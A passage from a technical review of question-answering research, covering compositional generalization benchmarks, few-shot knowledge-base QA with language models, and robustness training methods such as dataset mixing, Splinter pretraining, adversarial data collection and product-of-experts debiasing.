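A program generated CFQ's 239,357 questions and their SPARQL queries from a set of rules, and recorded which rules it used for each. The rules are the atoms, and groups of connected rules are the compounds. Let p be the share of each atom or compound in training, and q its share in the test. The divergence between the two sets is:

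D = 1 − Σ p^α q^(1−α)

D is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have nothing in common. α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The lower value makes the compound measure depend mostly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. For example, in a simplified dataset with two compounds that each make up half of the test set, D is 0.46 if one of them never occurs in training, but 0.13 if it makes up just 1% of training.

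Keysers and colleagues looked for splits with as much compound divergence as possible, while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. They compared these with more common ways of dividing CFQ:

| How the data were divided | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| No query pattern in both training and test | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| By length of query | 0.033 | 0.176 |
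| Maximum compound divergence (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 |

Splitting CFQ so that training and test questions share no query patterns, which resembles GrailQA's compositional rule, made hardly any difference to the compounds. CFQ has so many similar patterns that a new one usually consists of familiar pieces. This may not be true of GrailQA, which has far fewer templates. The same kind of split on SCAN, a dataset of simple commands, gave a compound divergence of 0.221.

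Keysers and colleagues trained three standard neural architectures, and all three failed to generalize to the new combinations. Accuracy fell sharply as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up on larger training sets, cites evidence that the same relationship holds for architectures designed to combine familiar parts.

CFQ isolates the effect of combination better than GrailQA does. Researchers normally replace CFQ's entity names with placeholders, so linking errors don't affect the result. On GrailQA, the better entity linker alone raised RnG-KBQA's compositional F1 from 63.2 to 71.2. But CFQ's questions are less natural; one asks whether five films "were executive produced, edited, directed, and written by a screenwriter's parent".

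### Changes in wording

A system can have seen every schema item in a question during training and still fail because of how the question is phrased. Shu and Yu measured this sensitivity to phrasing by calculating the standard deviation of F1 (on a 0-to-1 scale) across the phrasings of each query template, then averaging over templates. A lower deviation means more consistent results. On GrailQA's validation set, TIARA's deviation was 0.017 for i.i.d. questions, 0.203 for compositional ones and 0.181 for zero-shot ones.

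TIARA seems to be much more sensitive to wording when the query is new, but the way GrailQA divides its questions probably exaggerates the difference. TIARA's overall deviation of 0.066 is possible only if i.i.d. templates make up about 70% of the templates averaged. These templates account for just 25% of the questions, so many of them must have only one or two questions each, and a template with one question has a deviation of zero however sensitive the system is.

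A low deviation also isn't necessarily good, because a system that fails on every phrasing has no deviation. On GraphQuestions, TIARA's deviation was 0.157, lower than on GrailQA's compositional questions, although its F1 was much worse.

### From GrailQA to WebQSP

In another test, Shu and Yu changed both the wording and the mix of schema items. They took a TIARA model trained on GrailQA and ran it on WebQSP without any WebQSP training. Its F1 was 28.5, or 33.5 when given the correct entities.

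To show the cost of changing datasets, Shu and Yu contrast an F1 of 43.0 without WebQSP training with 79.6 after it. But these scores come from different systems. The 43.0 belongs to RANKING, which received the correct entities, and the 79.6 belongs to Pangu, which had to work with an entity linker's output. Other results from the same papers allow a fairer comparison:

| System | Entities | No WebQSP training | Full WebQSP training |
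|---|---|---|---|
| RANKING | Correct ones given | 43 | 67 |
| TIARA | Correct ones given | 33.5 | 78.9 |
| TIARA | From a linker | 28.5 | 76.7 |

The systems in the first column were trained on GrailQA, and those in the last column were trained only on WebQSP. RANKING had an F1 of 70 when Gu and colleagues trained it on both datasets. The loss is therefore 24 to 27 points for RANKING and 45 to 48 for TIARA. Shu and Yu's conclusion thus holds without the mismatched comparison.

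TIARA scored 20 points higher than RANKING on GrailQA but about ten points lower when tested on WebQSP without further training. Two research groups ran these tests, so differences in set-up may explain some of this. Even so, a higher GrailQA score didn't guarantee better results on another dataset.

The query language could explain part of the loss, but it can't explain most of it. GrailQA's S-expressions can't express every query in WebQSP, and training on GrailQA wouldn't fix that. But TIARA also writes S-expressions when trained on WebQSP, and it scores 78.9.

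The wording probably matters more. GrailQA's crowdworkers rephrased questions that began as queries, so their words tend to stay close to the schema. Shu and Yu measured the similarity between questions and the names of the relations they need on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.47 for GrailQA and 0.30 for WebQSP. Systems that match questions to schema names therefore have weaker clues in WebQSP, and GrailQA's zero-shot scores may overstate how well systems handle questions that people write without seeing a query first.

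## Knowledge-base question answering with few labelled examples

Most of the GrailQA systems described so far trained on its 44,337 questions, each paired with a correct query. An organisation with its own knowledge base would have to pay experts to write such queries, and might end up with only a hundred, or ten. From late 2022, researchers tried to work with that few examples by putting them in a large language model's prompt.

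A query works only if every name in it is exactly right, but the model has no full list of the names in the knowledge base. Freebase's full schema, let alone its entities, was too large to fit in the prompts of the time.

### KB-BINDER corrects a rough draft

Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot In-context Learning for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, let the model guess the names and repaired them afterwards. Their system, KB-BINDER, used Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on program code. It works like this:

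1. The prompt shows Codex some questions with their S-expressions: 40 for GrailQA, or 100 for WebQSP and GraphQuestions. Freebase's entity codes mean nothing to a language model, so the prompt uses names instead, such as "Data Compression" for `m.0279m`.
2. Codex writes a draft query for the new question. The draft can have the right structure and the wrong names. In one case, Codex might write `medicine.manufactured_drug.shape` when the real relation is `medicine.manufactured_drug_form.shape`.
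3. A program looks up each entity name in the draft. If Freebase has entities with exactly that name, the program keeps the 15 most popular. Otherwise it searches for similar names.
4. For each relation in the draft, the program searches Freebase using the drafted name and the question together. It keeps the ten best matches that lie within two steps of the entities.
5. The program fills these names into the draft, runs the resulting queries and records the answers.
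6. It repeats the process for six drafts and returns the most common answer.

KB-BINDER scored 56.0 F1 on GrailQA with 40 examples, close to the 58.0 that RANKING with BERT reached after training on the full dataset. TIARA, also trained on the full dataset, scored 78.5.

The most common problem was a first draft with the wrong structure, which the binding steps can't fix. On 500 GrailQA validation questions, the first draft had the right structure 66% of the time, while the program found the right entities 90% of the time and the right relations 78%.

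A small schema makes the task much easier. On MetaQA, a dataset about films with only dozens of relations, KB-BINDER used five examples and got the top answer right on 99.6% of two-step questions and 96.4% of three-step ones.

### Pangu scores queries that a program builds

In Pangu, Gu and colleagues used the language model only to score queries that a program builds. The program takes every name from the knowledge base, so a query can't contain an invented relation or a syntax error.

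One of their test questions is "which software falls into both continuous integration and build automation genres?" The search can reach the right query as follows:

1. An entity linker finds the two genres.
2. The program looks up every relation attached to either genre and turns each into a short query. The model scores these queries, and the program keeps the best few. Suppose they include `(JOIN software_genre continuous_integration)` and `(JOIN software_genre build_automation)`.
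3. The program runs both queries and uses the results to list valid extensions. It can add a class, follow another relation, count the results or pick the largest or smallest. Because the two sets of results overlap, it can also intersect them, and the model gives the intersection the highest score.
4. The program extends the query again. The best candidate now restricts the intersection to the class `software`.
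5. No further extension scores higher, so the search stops and returns the query from step 4.

ArcaneQA, an earlier system that writes queries one token at a time, left out one of the two genres. Its rules prevent invalid queries, but the incomplete query was valid. Gu and colleagues argue that one wrong token can ruin a whole query in such a system, whereas Pangu compares whole candidates.

They fine-tuned smaller models to do the scoring, but used Codex without any training. Its score for a candidate query c and a question u is:

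s(u, c) = P(c | u) × 0.7ⁿ

P(c | u) is the probability that Codex would write c after seeing the examples and the question, and n is the largest number of times that any single relation appears in c. Codex tended to favour queries that repeated a relation, so Gu and colleagues added the 0.7ⁿ penalty and tuned it on ten training examples. The penalty can also lower the score of a correct query. The correct query for the software question uses `software_genre` twice, so the formula multiplies its probability by 0.49, whereas it would multiply the probability of an incomplete query with only one genre by 0.7.

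Scoring every candidate is slow, so the Codex version kept only two queries after each round. Gu and colleagues examined 200 of the wrong queries it produced on GrailQA when given 100 labelled examples. About a quarter used the wrong schema items, and another quarter lacked conditions or relations. They attribute the missing parts to the narrow search and to Codex's bias towards short queries. In the fine-tuned version of Pangu, by contrast, 62% of errors came from entities that the linker had missed.

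The lack of training reduced accuracy most on complex questions. On queries with one relation, Codex with 100 examples had an F1 of 73.9 and the fine-tuned T5 model had 87.0. On queries with two relations, Codex fell to 43.4 and T5 to 78.4.

### When more examples help

Gu and colleagues tested Codex with pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 labelled questions, which they drew at random from each training set. The prompt always contained ten examples, the ones in the pool whose wording was closest to the test question. A larger pool therefore made the prompt more relevant without making it longer. These are F1 scores on the test sets, with the fine-tuned T5 version for comparison:

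| Labelled examples | GrailQA i.i.d. | GrailQA compositional | GrailQA zero-shot | GraphQuestions | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.1 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 42.8 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 | 43.3 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 61.1 | 44.3 | 68.3 |
| Full training set (T5) | 88.8 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 62.2 | 79.6 |

Increasing the number of labelled examples from 10 to 1,000 added 22 points on WebQSP and 16 on GrailQA's i.i.d. questions, but only three on GrailQA's zero-shot questions and less than two on GraphQuestions.

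Labelled examples help in two ways. First, they show the model what a query looks like, which takes very few examples. In a separate test on 500 GrailQA questions, with the correct entities given, Codex found the right query more than half the time with a single labelled example. Second, they show which relation a phrase refers to, but this helps only if the new question needs the same relation.

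GrailQA's i.i.d. questions are i.i.d. only for a system that has the full training set. With a pool of ten examples, nearly every test question involves something new, so the i.i.d. and zero-shot scores start out almost equal. As the pool grows, more i.i.d. questions have a match in it. If a query template has 13 questions in the training set, the chance that at least one of them is in the pool is 0.3% for a pool of 10, 3% for 100 and 26% for 1,000. For a zero-shot question, the chance stays at zero because the training set has no questions from its subject domain.

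Almost every test question in GraphQuestions needs an unseen schema item, which makes the dataset similar to the zero-shot level. WebQSP is split randomly, so most of its test questions use schema items from the training set.

This explanation fits the compositional score less well. The score rose by 12.5 points between 10 and 100 examples, then hardly changed. A hundred examples contain fewer than 200 of the 3,720 relations in GrailQA, so matching relations probably can't account for most of that rise, but a better selection of query structures might.

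Li and colleagues ran a related experiment with KB-BINDER. Instead of using the same random examples for every question, one version searched the whole labelled training set for the examples most similar to each test question. These are F1 scores with six drafts:

| Test questions | Same random examples | Most similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 53.2 | 74.4 |
| GrailQA i.i.d. | 57.4 | 77.4 |
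| GrailQA compositional | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| GrailQA zero-shot | 55.1 | 49.9 |
| GraphQuestions | 39.5 | 38.7 |

The gains again come where test questions resemble training questions. The five-point loss at the zero-shot level may mean that similar examples can mislead Codex. An example from another subject could share the question's wording but use a different relation, which Codex might copy. Nobody tested this directly, and the loss may partly reflect which 40 random examples the other version received.

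### What "few-shot" leaves out

KB-BINDER's paper reports 74.4 on WebQSP as a "100-shot" result, but the system chose the 100 examples in its prompt from 3,098 labelled questions. Someone with only 100 labelled questions should expect a result nearer to 53.2. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) lists the 74.4 among few-shot results and gives KB-BINDER's number of examples as 100, which makes it look as if 100 labelled questions were enough.

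Pangu's results on GrailQA depend on labelled data in a less obvious way. Codex had only 10, 100 or 1,000 examples to work from, but the entities came from TIARA's linker, which its developers had trained on GrailQA. KB-BINDER took entity names from its own drafts. Their overall GrailQA scores, 56.3 for Pangu with ten examples and 56.0 for KB-BINDER with 40, are therefore not directly comparable.

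Some later systems use few labels but a lot of other data. KBQA-o1, for example, starts from 40 annotated solutions but also trains on its own attempts at many unlabelled questions. *MCTS-KBQA* (2025) omits a direct comparison with KBQA-o1 for this reason.

### Why KB-BINDER's score fell to 42.2

KB-BINDER's own paper reports an F1 of 56.0 on GrailQA, but *KnowCoder-A1* (2025), a paper on training KBQA agents, lists it at 42.2 and names Codex as the model. The Codex label is almost certainly a mistake, because the overall score and the scores at the three GrailQA levels match those from a re-run with gpt-3.5-turbo. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported that re-run in *Code-Style In-Context Learning for Knowledge-Based Question Answering*, and used gpt-3.5-turbo because OpenAI had withdrawn Codex.

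| Run by | Model | GrailQA questions | F1, one draft | F1, six drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Codex | Test set | 51.6 | 56.0 |
| Nie and colleagues | gpt-3.5-turbo | Validation set | 42.2 | 50.8 |

Much of the difference between 56.0 and 42.2 arises because one score comes from six drafts and the other from one. When both use six drafts, the gap is 5.2 points. The change of model may explain the remaining gap, but the two groups also used different test questions and different random examples. Nie and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three runs of the six-draft version.

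Extra drafts were especially useful with gpt-3.5-turbo because 20% of its S-expression queries were malformed when it wrote only one draft. KB-Coder, a system by Nie and colleagues, asks for a series of Python function calls instead, since language models have seen far more Python. This cut malformed queries to 3%, but F1 rose only from 42.2 to 44.9, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Most of the repaired queries probably still had the wrong relations or structure.

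They also gave the model the Freebase relation whose name best matched the question. Removing this relation sharply reduced F1 at the zero-shot level but made little difference at the other two levels. This result agrees with the TIARA experiment in which Shu and colleagues withheld the schema items.

### FuSIC-KBQA borrows training from another dataset

An organisation with 100 labelled questions of its own can also use the thousands that researchers have published for other subjects. Patidar, Sawhney and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Transfer Learning for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, designed FuSIC-KBQA for this situation. The public dataset is the "source", and the organisation's own questions are the "target".

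1. The developers train retrievers from TIARA and Pangu on the source dataset, then fine-tune them briefly on the 100 target examples. For each new question, the retrievers suggest relations, classes and paths through the knowledge base.
2. GPT-4 picks the most relevant suggestions.
3. GPT-4 receives the question, these suggestions and about five solved examples from the target, and writes a SPARQL query.
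4. A program runs the query. If the answer is empty, it tells GPT-4, which tries again, up to four times.

Step 4 catches only empty answers. If GPT-4 left the capacity condition out of the theatre question, the query would return some theatres and the program would accept it.

Patidar and colleagues tested four pairs of source and target datasets. Two of the targets are subsets of larger datasets. GrailQA-Tech covers technical subjects such as medicine and spaceflight, and GraphQuestions-Pop covers subjects such as food and comic books. In those two pairs, over 97% of the target questions use a relation that the source training data lack, compared with about half in the other two pairs.

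For comparison, they gave GPT-4 to KB-BINDER and to gf-LLM, their name for a simpler system by Shu and Yu that passes one retriever's suggestions to a language model. These are F1 scores with 100 target examples, except in the last column:

| Source → target | TIARA | Pangu | KB-BINDER | gf-LLM | FuSIC-KBQA | FuSIC-KBQA, no target examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA → GraphQuestions | 50.1 | 63.2 | 35.2 | 52.5 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
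| GrailQA → WebQSP | 40.6 | 45.3 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| WebQSP → GrailQA-Tech | 48.2 | 51.0 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| WebQSP → GraphQuestions-Pop | 37.3 | 36.7 | 31.5 | 46.6 | 61.6 | 61.7 |

FuSIC-KBQA did best on every pair, by 5.9 to 15 points. Each score comes from a sample of 500 questions, so the margin of error is at most 4.4 points either way by the usual normal approximation, or about six by Hoeffding's stricter inequality. The differences between systems are more reliable than either margin suggests because the systems answered the same questions. But the researchers ran each GPT-4 system only once because of the cost, so nobody knows how much the scores would change with another run or another 100 examples.

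The last two columns compare FuSIC-KBQA with and without the 100 target examples. The examples added 8.5 points on WebQSP, where the test questions resemble them. On the two GraphQuestions targets, they raised one score by 1.6 points and lowered the other by 0.1. Patidar and colleagues use "zero-shot" in the last column for the no-example setting, not for GrailQA's zero-shot level.

The query language had a surprisingly large effect. A version with only TIARA's retriever lost between 8 and 15 points in the no-example setting when it wrote S-expressions instead of SPARQL. With the target examples, it lost 6 or 7 points on three of the pairs and gained slightly on the fourth. GPT-4 had presumably seen much more SPARQL than S-expressions in pretraining.

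With 100 target examples, replacing GPT-4 with Mixtral, a smaller open-weight model, lowered FuSIC-KBQA's score by 15 to 27 points. Part of its lead over TIARA and the fine-tuned Pangu therefore comes from using a stronger model, although KB-BINDER and gf-LLM also used GPT-4.

Patidar and colleagues also trained and tested on GrailQA alone, to see how the systems compared as the training set grew. These F1 scores are again from 500 validation questions:

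| Training questions | TIARA | Pangu | RetinaQA | FuSIC-KBQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,217 (5%) | 64.8 | 69.5 | 62.4 | 74.5 |
| 4,434 (10%) | 67.2 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| 44,337 (100%) | 82.6 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 83.6 |

With 5% of the training data, FuSIC-KBQA led Pangu by five points. With all the training data, the four systems scored within about two points of each other, with RetinaQA, a newer fine-tuned system, slightly ahead. Prompting a large model compensated for missing training data but helped little once the data were plentiful.

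All of these tests use Freebase. To test on a different knowledge base, the researchers collected 70 real questions from students about the Microsoft Academic Knowledge Graph, a database of research publications. They used five as examples and 65 for testing, with GrailQA as the source dataset. TIARA scored an F1 of 5.7, gf-LLM 13.8 and FuSIC-KBQA 45.6.

FuSIC-KBQA's lead is too large to be sampling noise, since even the Hoeffding margin for 65 questions is only about 17 points. But this schema was small enough to fit in a prompt, and FuSIC-KBQA gave all of it to GPT-4 without using a trained retriever. The result is evidence that showing a strong model the schema helps, but not that training on GrailQA helped with academic publications. The low scores of the two systems that did rely on a GrailQA-trained retriever suggest that this training helped very little.

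### GRASP explores the knowledge base without examples

Codex has been retired, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Newer models can often do without labelled examples because they can look things up in the knowledge base themselves. Walter and Bast's GRASP system gives a language model functions for searching entities and relations, listing facts and running trial queries. It uses the same instructions for every knowledge base.

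Walter and Bast use the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" to illustrate the difficulties. In Wikidata, "governor of Ohio" is a single entity, which the query has to connect to a person through the relation "position held". Wikidata attaches the start and end dates to that fact, and a governor still in office has no end date. An unaided model tends to invent the code for the entity. With GRASP, the model can search for the entity, see its relations, run a query and revise it if the result looks wrong.

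They also tested whether solved examples still helped. These are F1 scores for GRASP with GPT-4.1 mini, on up to 200 questions from each dataset:

| Dataset | Knowledge base | No examples | Three random examples | Three most similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Freebase | 46.1 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| WikiWebQuestions | Wikidata | 71.5 | 70.5 | 79.7 |
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 66.7 | 70.8 | 67.8 |

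WikiWebQuestions adapts WebQSP to Wikidata. Random examples added 11 points on the Freebase version and nothing on the Wikidata one. The model may already have learned how Wikidata organises facts, and learned less about Freebase, which had closed years earlier. Examples similar to the test question helped on both versions. They came from the full training sets, which probably contain paraphrases of some test questions, so this gain has the same limitation as KB-BINDER's 74.4. With samples of 200, the margin of error is about seven points by the normal approximation, and the differences on QALD-10 are much smaller than that.

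With the larger GPT-4.1 and an added step in which the model checks its own query, GRASP scored 62.2 on WebQSP without any examples. KB-BINDER and Pangu had scored 53.2 and 54.5 with 100 examples. The comparison is rough because GRASP's scoring is a little more lenient and covers fewer questions, but it suggests that better models and the freedom to explore the knowledge base improved results more than 100 labelled questions did.

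This didn't hold for every knowledge base. On samples of up to 50 questions, the same version of GRASP scored 51.0 on a benchmark about DBLP, a computer science bibliography, but 20.7 on UniProt, which covers proteins, and 17.3 on OpenStreetMap. The queries for the last two are more complex, and some depend on conventions that are hard to guess. In OpenStreetMap's data, the obvious relation for finding the members of a group, `ogc:sfContains`, doesn't work. During its searches, the model came across the relations that do work but didn't follow them up. A single solved example might have pointed it to the right ones.

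By 2026, general-purpose models had improved further. For the *GAPD* paper of May 2026, Sun and colleagues ran Kimi-K2.5 inside the KBQA-R1 system without fine-tuning. The model scored 73.3 on WebQSP, close to the 75.6 of the fully trained RnG-KBQA.

Developers still put examples in prompts when they have them, but a small number can give most of the benefit. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) reports tests of a system with 0 to 20 examples on English and Spanish questions about DBpedia, a knowledge base drawn from Wikipedia. Performance levelled off after ten examples, while the cost of each question kept rising. Adding examples written by a language model made no significant difference. Smeros, Emonet and colleagues (2026) report in *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* that the system came first of eight in that year's competition for turning questions into SPARQL.

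## Training changes for systems that read text

Knowledge-base systems improved a great deal once they could look up names missing from their training questions. Reading-comprehension systems have less to look up, because the passage already contains the answer. Researchers have mostly tried to make these systems more robust by changing the training data or the training objective.

### Training on several datasets

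In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) tested whether a mixture of datasets prepares a model for new ones better than a single dataset does. They fine-tuned BERT-Base on 75,000 questions from one source, or on 15,000 from each of five: SQuAD, NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one Wikipedia paragraph. They then tested each model on five other datasets. These are exact-match percentages, and the last column is a simple average:

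| Training questions | CQ | CWQ | ComQA | WikiHop | DROP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 75,000 | 23.6 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 13.1 |
| TriviaQA with Google snippets, 75,000 | 35.4 | 19.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 18.7 |
| Mixture of five, 75,000 | 34.0 | 18.2 | 30.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 20.7 |
| Mixture of five, 375,000 | 36.1 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| The test dataset's own training set | 30.8 | 27.1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 36.1 |

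With the same number of training questions, the mixture beat SQuAD on all five datasets, so the gain came from variety. TriviaQA with Google snippets had the best average of any single source but did poorly on WikiHop and DROP. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask can mix sources to avoid picking one that does poorly on those questions.

Talmor and Berant report an average improvement of 26% when the training mixture grew from 37,000 to 375,000 questions, but this is a relative figure, and much of it comes from DROP, where the score rose from 6.3 to 11.3. The average relative gain on the other four datasets was about 13%. Even models trained on the largest mixture scored far below models trained on the dataset being tested, except on CQ, which has only about 1,300 training questions.

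Mixing datasets didn't lower scores on test questions from the same distribution as the training data. A BERT-Large model trained on all 375,000 questions beat separate BERT-Large models on NewsQA, SearchQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA by 1.5 to 2.7 points of exact match. On the AddSent version of SQuAD, which adds distracting sentences, F1 rose from 66.3 to 73.1. In both comparisons, the mixed model was also trained on several times as many questions.

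A system can score higher on both matching and shifted tests without narrowing the gap between them. Many of the multi-dataset systems from the competition that Fisch and colleagues ran did so on the rebuilt SQuAD tests.

Training on a mixture first is also useful when a developer has some labelled questions from the target dataset. When a model trained on the 75,000-question mixture was fine-tuned on up to 15,000 target questions, its average on the five datasets rose to 39.0, compared with 35.9 for a model trained on the target questions alone. The gain was largest on CQ, at 12 points, but on WikiHop the model did slightly worse than one trained on WikiHop alone.

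### Pretraining that resembles the task

*Few-Shot Question Answering by Pretraining Span Selection* (Ram, Kirstain and colleagues, 2021) studies what a model can learn from far fewer than 15,000 labelled questions, between 16 and about 1,000. BERT-style pretraining hides words and trains the model to guess them, often from the words next to them. Finding an answer, however, requires connecting a question to a distant part of the passage, and a handful of examples may be too few to teach that.

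Their model, Splinter, practises something closer to the real task during pretraining, using ordinary text without labels:

1. A program finds phrases that occur more than once in a passage. In one example, "Roosevelt" occurs three times.
2. It keeps one occurrence and replaces the others with a question marker. One sentence now has a gap before "first coined the term United Nations".
3. The model has to point to the remaining "Roosevelt" in the passage.
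4. In fine-tuning, the same marker follows a real question, and the model again points to a phrase in the passage.

Splinter also changes how the model chooses the phrase. A standard model compares every word in the passage with one fixed vector to find where the answer starts. Splinter computes that vector from the question marker:

P(answer starts at word i) = exp(xᵢᵀ S x_q) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼᵀ S x_q)

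Here xᵢ is the model's vector for word i, x_q is its vector for the marker, and S is a matrix learned in training. A second matrix does the same for the end of the answer.

For a fair comparison, Ram and colleagues retrained an existing model of the same size, SpanBERT, with Splinter's code, data and settings. These are F1 scores, averaged over five random training samples except in the last row:

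| Labelled examples | SQuAD, SpanBERT | SQuAD, Splinter | TextbookQA, SpanBERT | TextbookQA, Splinter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18.2 | 54.6 | 7.5 | 19.4 |
| 32 | 25.8 | 59.2 | 7.6 | 27.6 |
| 64 | 45.8 | 65.2 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| 128 | 55.8 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 42.6 |
| 1,024 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 45.7 | 54.5 |
| Full training set | 92.0 | 92.2 | – | – |

Splinter led by 36 points on SQuAD with 16 training examples, but the lead almost vanished with the full training set. Its new way of choosing a phrase helped even without the new pretraining, but most of the gain with very few examples needed both.

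Splinter did less well on other subjects, needing 128 examples to reach 42.6 on TextbookQA. Its pretraining text included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. The training examples always came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the experiment shows that Splinter works with scarce data but doesn't test whether a model trained on 128 SQuAD questions would do well on Reddit posts.

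Later work tried to get a similar benefit without new pretraining. *Gotta* (2023) describes one such method, FewshotQA. It puts a blank between the question and the passage and fine-tunes the model to fill it in, as the model did with blanks during pretraining.

### Questions written to defeat a model

Another approach is to collect harder training questions. For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write questions about SQuAD passages that a model would get wrong. A worker wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and the model then answered the question. If the two answers overlapped with an F1 above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again.

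The researchers did this with three models: BiDAF, which predates BERT, then BERT, and then RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained version of BERT. Each time they collected 10,000 training questions. For comparison, they took 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions on the same passages. These are F1 scores for RoBERTa after training on each set:

| 10,000 training questions | SQuAD | Questions that beat RoBERTa | DROP | Natural Questions |
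|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Written to beat BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 | 55.4 | 66.9 |
| Written to beat BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| Written to beat RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 | 51.2 | 61.6 |

Training on adversarial questions greatly improved performance on other adversarial questions. These include DROP's questions, because BiDAF was also used to reject easy ones. Performance on Natural Questions, whose questions were not written to defeat a model, improved by at most four points. The stronger the model that workers had to beat when writing the training questions, the worse the trained system did on ordinary questions.

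RoBERTa's SQuAD score did not fall when it trained on all of SQuAD plus all 30,000 adversarial questions. It scored 86.9, compared with 86.3 after training on SQuAD alone. On the questions that had beaten RoBERTa, the added training data raised its score from 26.7 to 52.7. The original RoBERTa had scored 5.9 on these questions, and retraining it on SQuAD alone with new random seeds recovered about 21 points, so part of what workers found was a weakness of one particular copy of the model.

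The ordinary questions in this comparison were written several years earlier by different workers. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) removed that difference by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model to beat. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of out-of-domain ones. This study has the stronger design for deciding which kind of question to pay for, and its results favour ordinary questions unless the developer expects users to try to trick the system.

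Developers can also generate adversarial questions automatically. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) trained a language model on SQuAD and the *Beat the AI* questions, then used it to write new questions about Wikipedia passages. Six question-answering models checked the results. A question kept its intended answer if at least five models agreed with that answer. Otherwise, it got a new answer if at least two models agreed on one, and the researchers discarded the remaining questions.

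RoBERTa trained first on 314,811 of these synthetic questions and then on the human-written ones. F1 rose from 53.1 to 58.0 on the questions that RoBERTa had previously answered incorrectly, and from 90.2 to 94.3 on SQuAD. Crowdworkers fooled the new system in 8.8% of attempts, compared with 17.6% for the system trained without synthetic questions.

Adding 1.5 million more synthetic questions from the same generator didn't make the system steadily more robust. On questions from other sources, this version scored 8.8 F1 points higher on SearchQA and 5.1 higher on NewsQA than a system trained only on human-written questions, but 5.3 lower on TriviaQA. Crowdworkers fooled it 12.3% of the time, more often than they fooled the version without the extra questions.

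### Training around a known shortcut

A developer who already knows the shortcut may be able to stop the model from learning it. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train a weak model that can use only the shortcut. They then train the main model together with the weak one, which they remove before testing.

The simplest version combines the two as a "product of experts". If the main model gives each possible answer a probability p and the weak model gives it a probability b, the combined probability is:

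p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

The combined prediction is found by multiplying p by b for each answer and rescaling the products to add up to 1. Training adjusts only the main model, but it measures the error on the combined prediction.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the shortcut points to A. The weak model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. The main model hasn't learned anything yet, so it gives each 0.5. The combined probability of A is:

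(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

With the usual training loss, an example raises the main model's raw score for the right answer in proportion to 1 minus the combined probability of that answer. If the combined probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, that factor is 0.1 when A is right and 0.9 when B is right.

If the shortcut is right on 90% of such training questions, the pushes towards A average 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the pushes towards B average 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. They cancel out, so the main model gains nothing by copying the shortcut. In ordinary training, every push would be 0.5, so the average would be 0.45 towards A and 0.05 towards B, and the model would learn to favour A. With the product, the model can reduce its error only by finding something else in the text that separates the questions where the shortcut is right from those where it is wrong.

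The mathematics assumes that, for any given answer, the shortcut cue is independent of everything else in the text. If it isn't, the main model may learn to predict against the shortcut to cancel out the weak model. Clark and colleagues therefore tried a second version, in which the main model learns how much weight to give the weak model's predictions on each question. On SQuAD it learned to give them almost none, so a third version adds a penalty to discourage this.

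For SQuAD, the weak model chose sentences that shared distinctive words with the question, which is the habit that Jia and Liang's distracting sentences exploit. The main model was an updated BiDAF. These are F1 scores:

| Training method | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6 | 42.5 | 53.9 |
| Product of experts | 78.6 | 47.2 | 57.7 |
| Learned trust | 80.4 | 42.3 | 53.5 |
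| Learned trust with penalty | 75.9 | 51.8 | 60.7 |

The more a method improved scores on distracting sentences, the more it lowered the ordinary SQuAD score. Some loss is expected because the shortcut works on most SQuAD questions. The weak model also answers the easy examples, which leaves the main model with less to learn from.

The trade-off was better on a version of TriviaQA from which Clark and colleagues had removed all training questions about places. The product raised exact match on questions about places from 41.2% to 44.4% and the i.i.d. score from 59.3% to 60.0%. When they removed questions about people instead, the gain was less than a point.

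Better pretraining helped more than any of these methods. In the figures Bowman collected, BERT-Base scored 64 on AddSent with ordinary fine-tuning, 12 points above the best debiased BiDAF.

### Trials that favour the method

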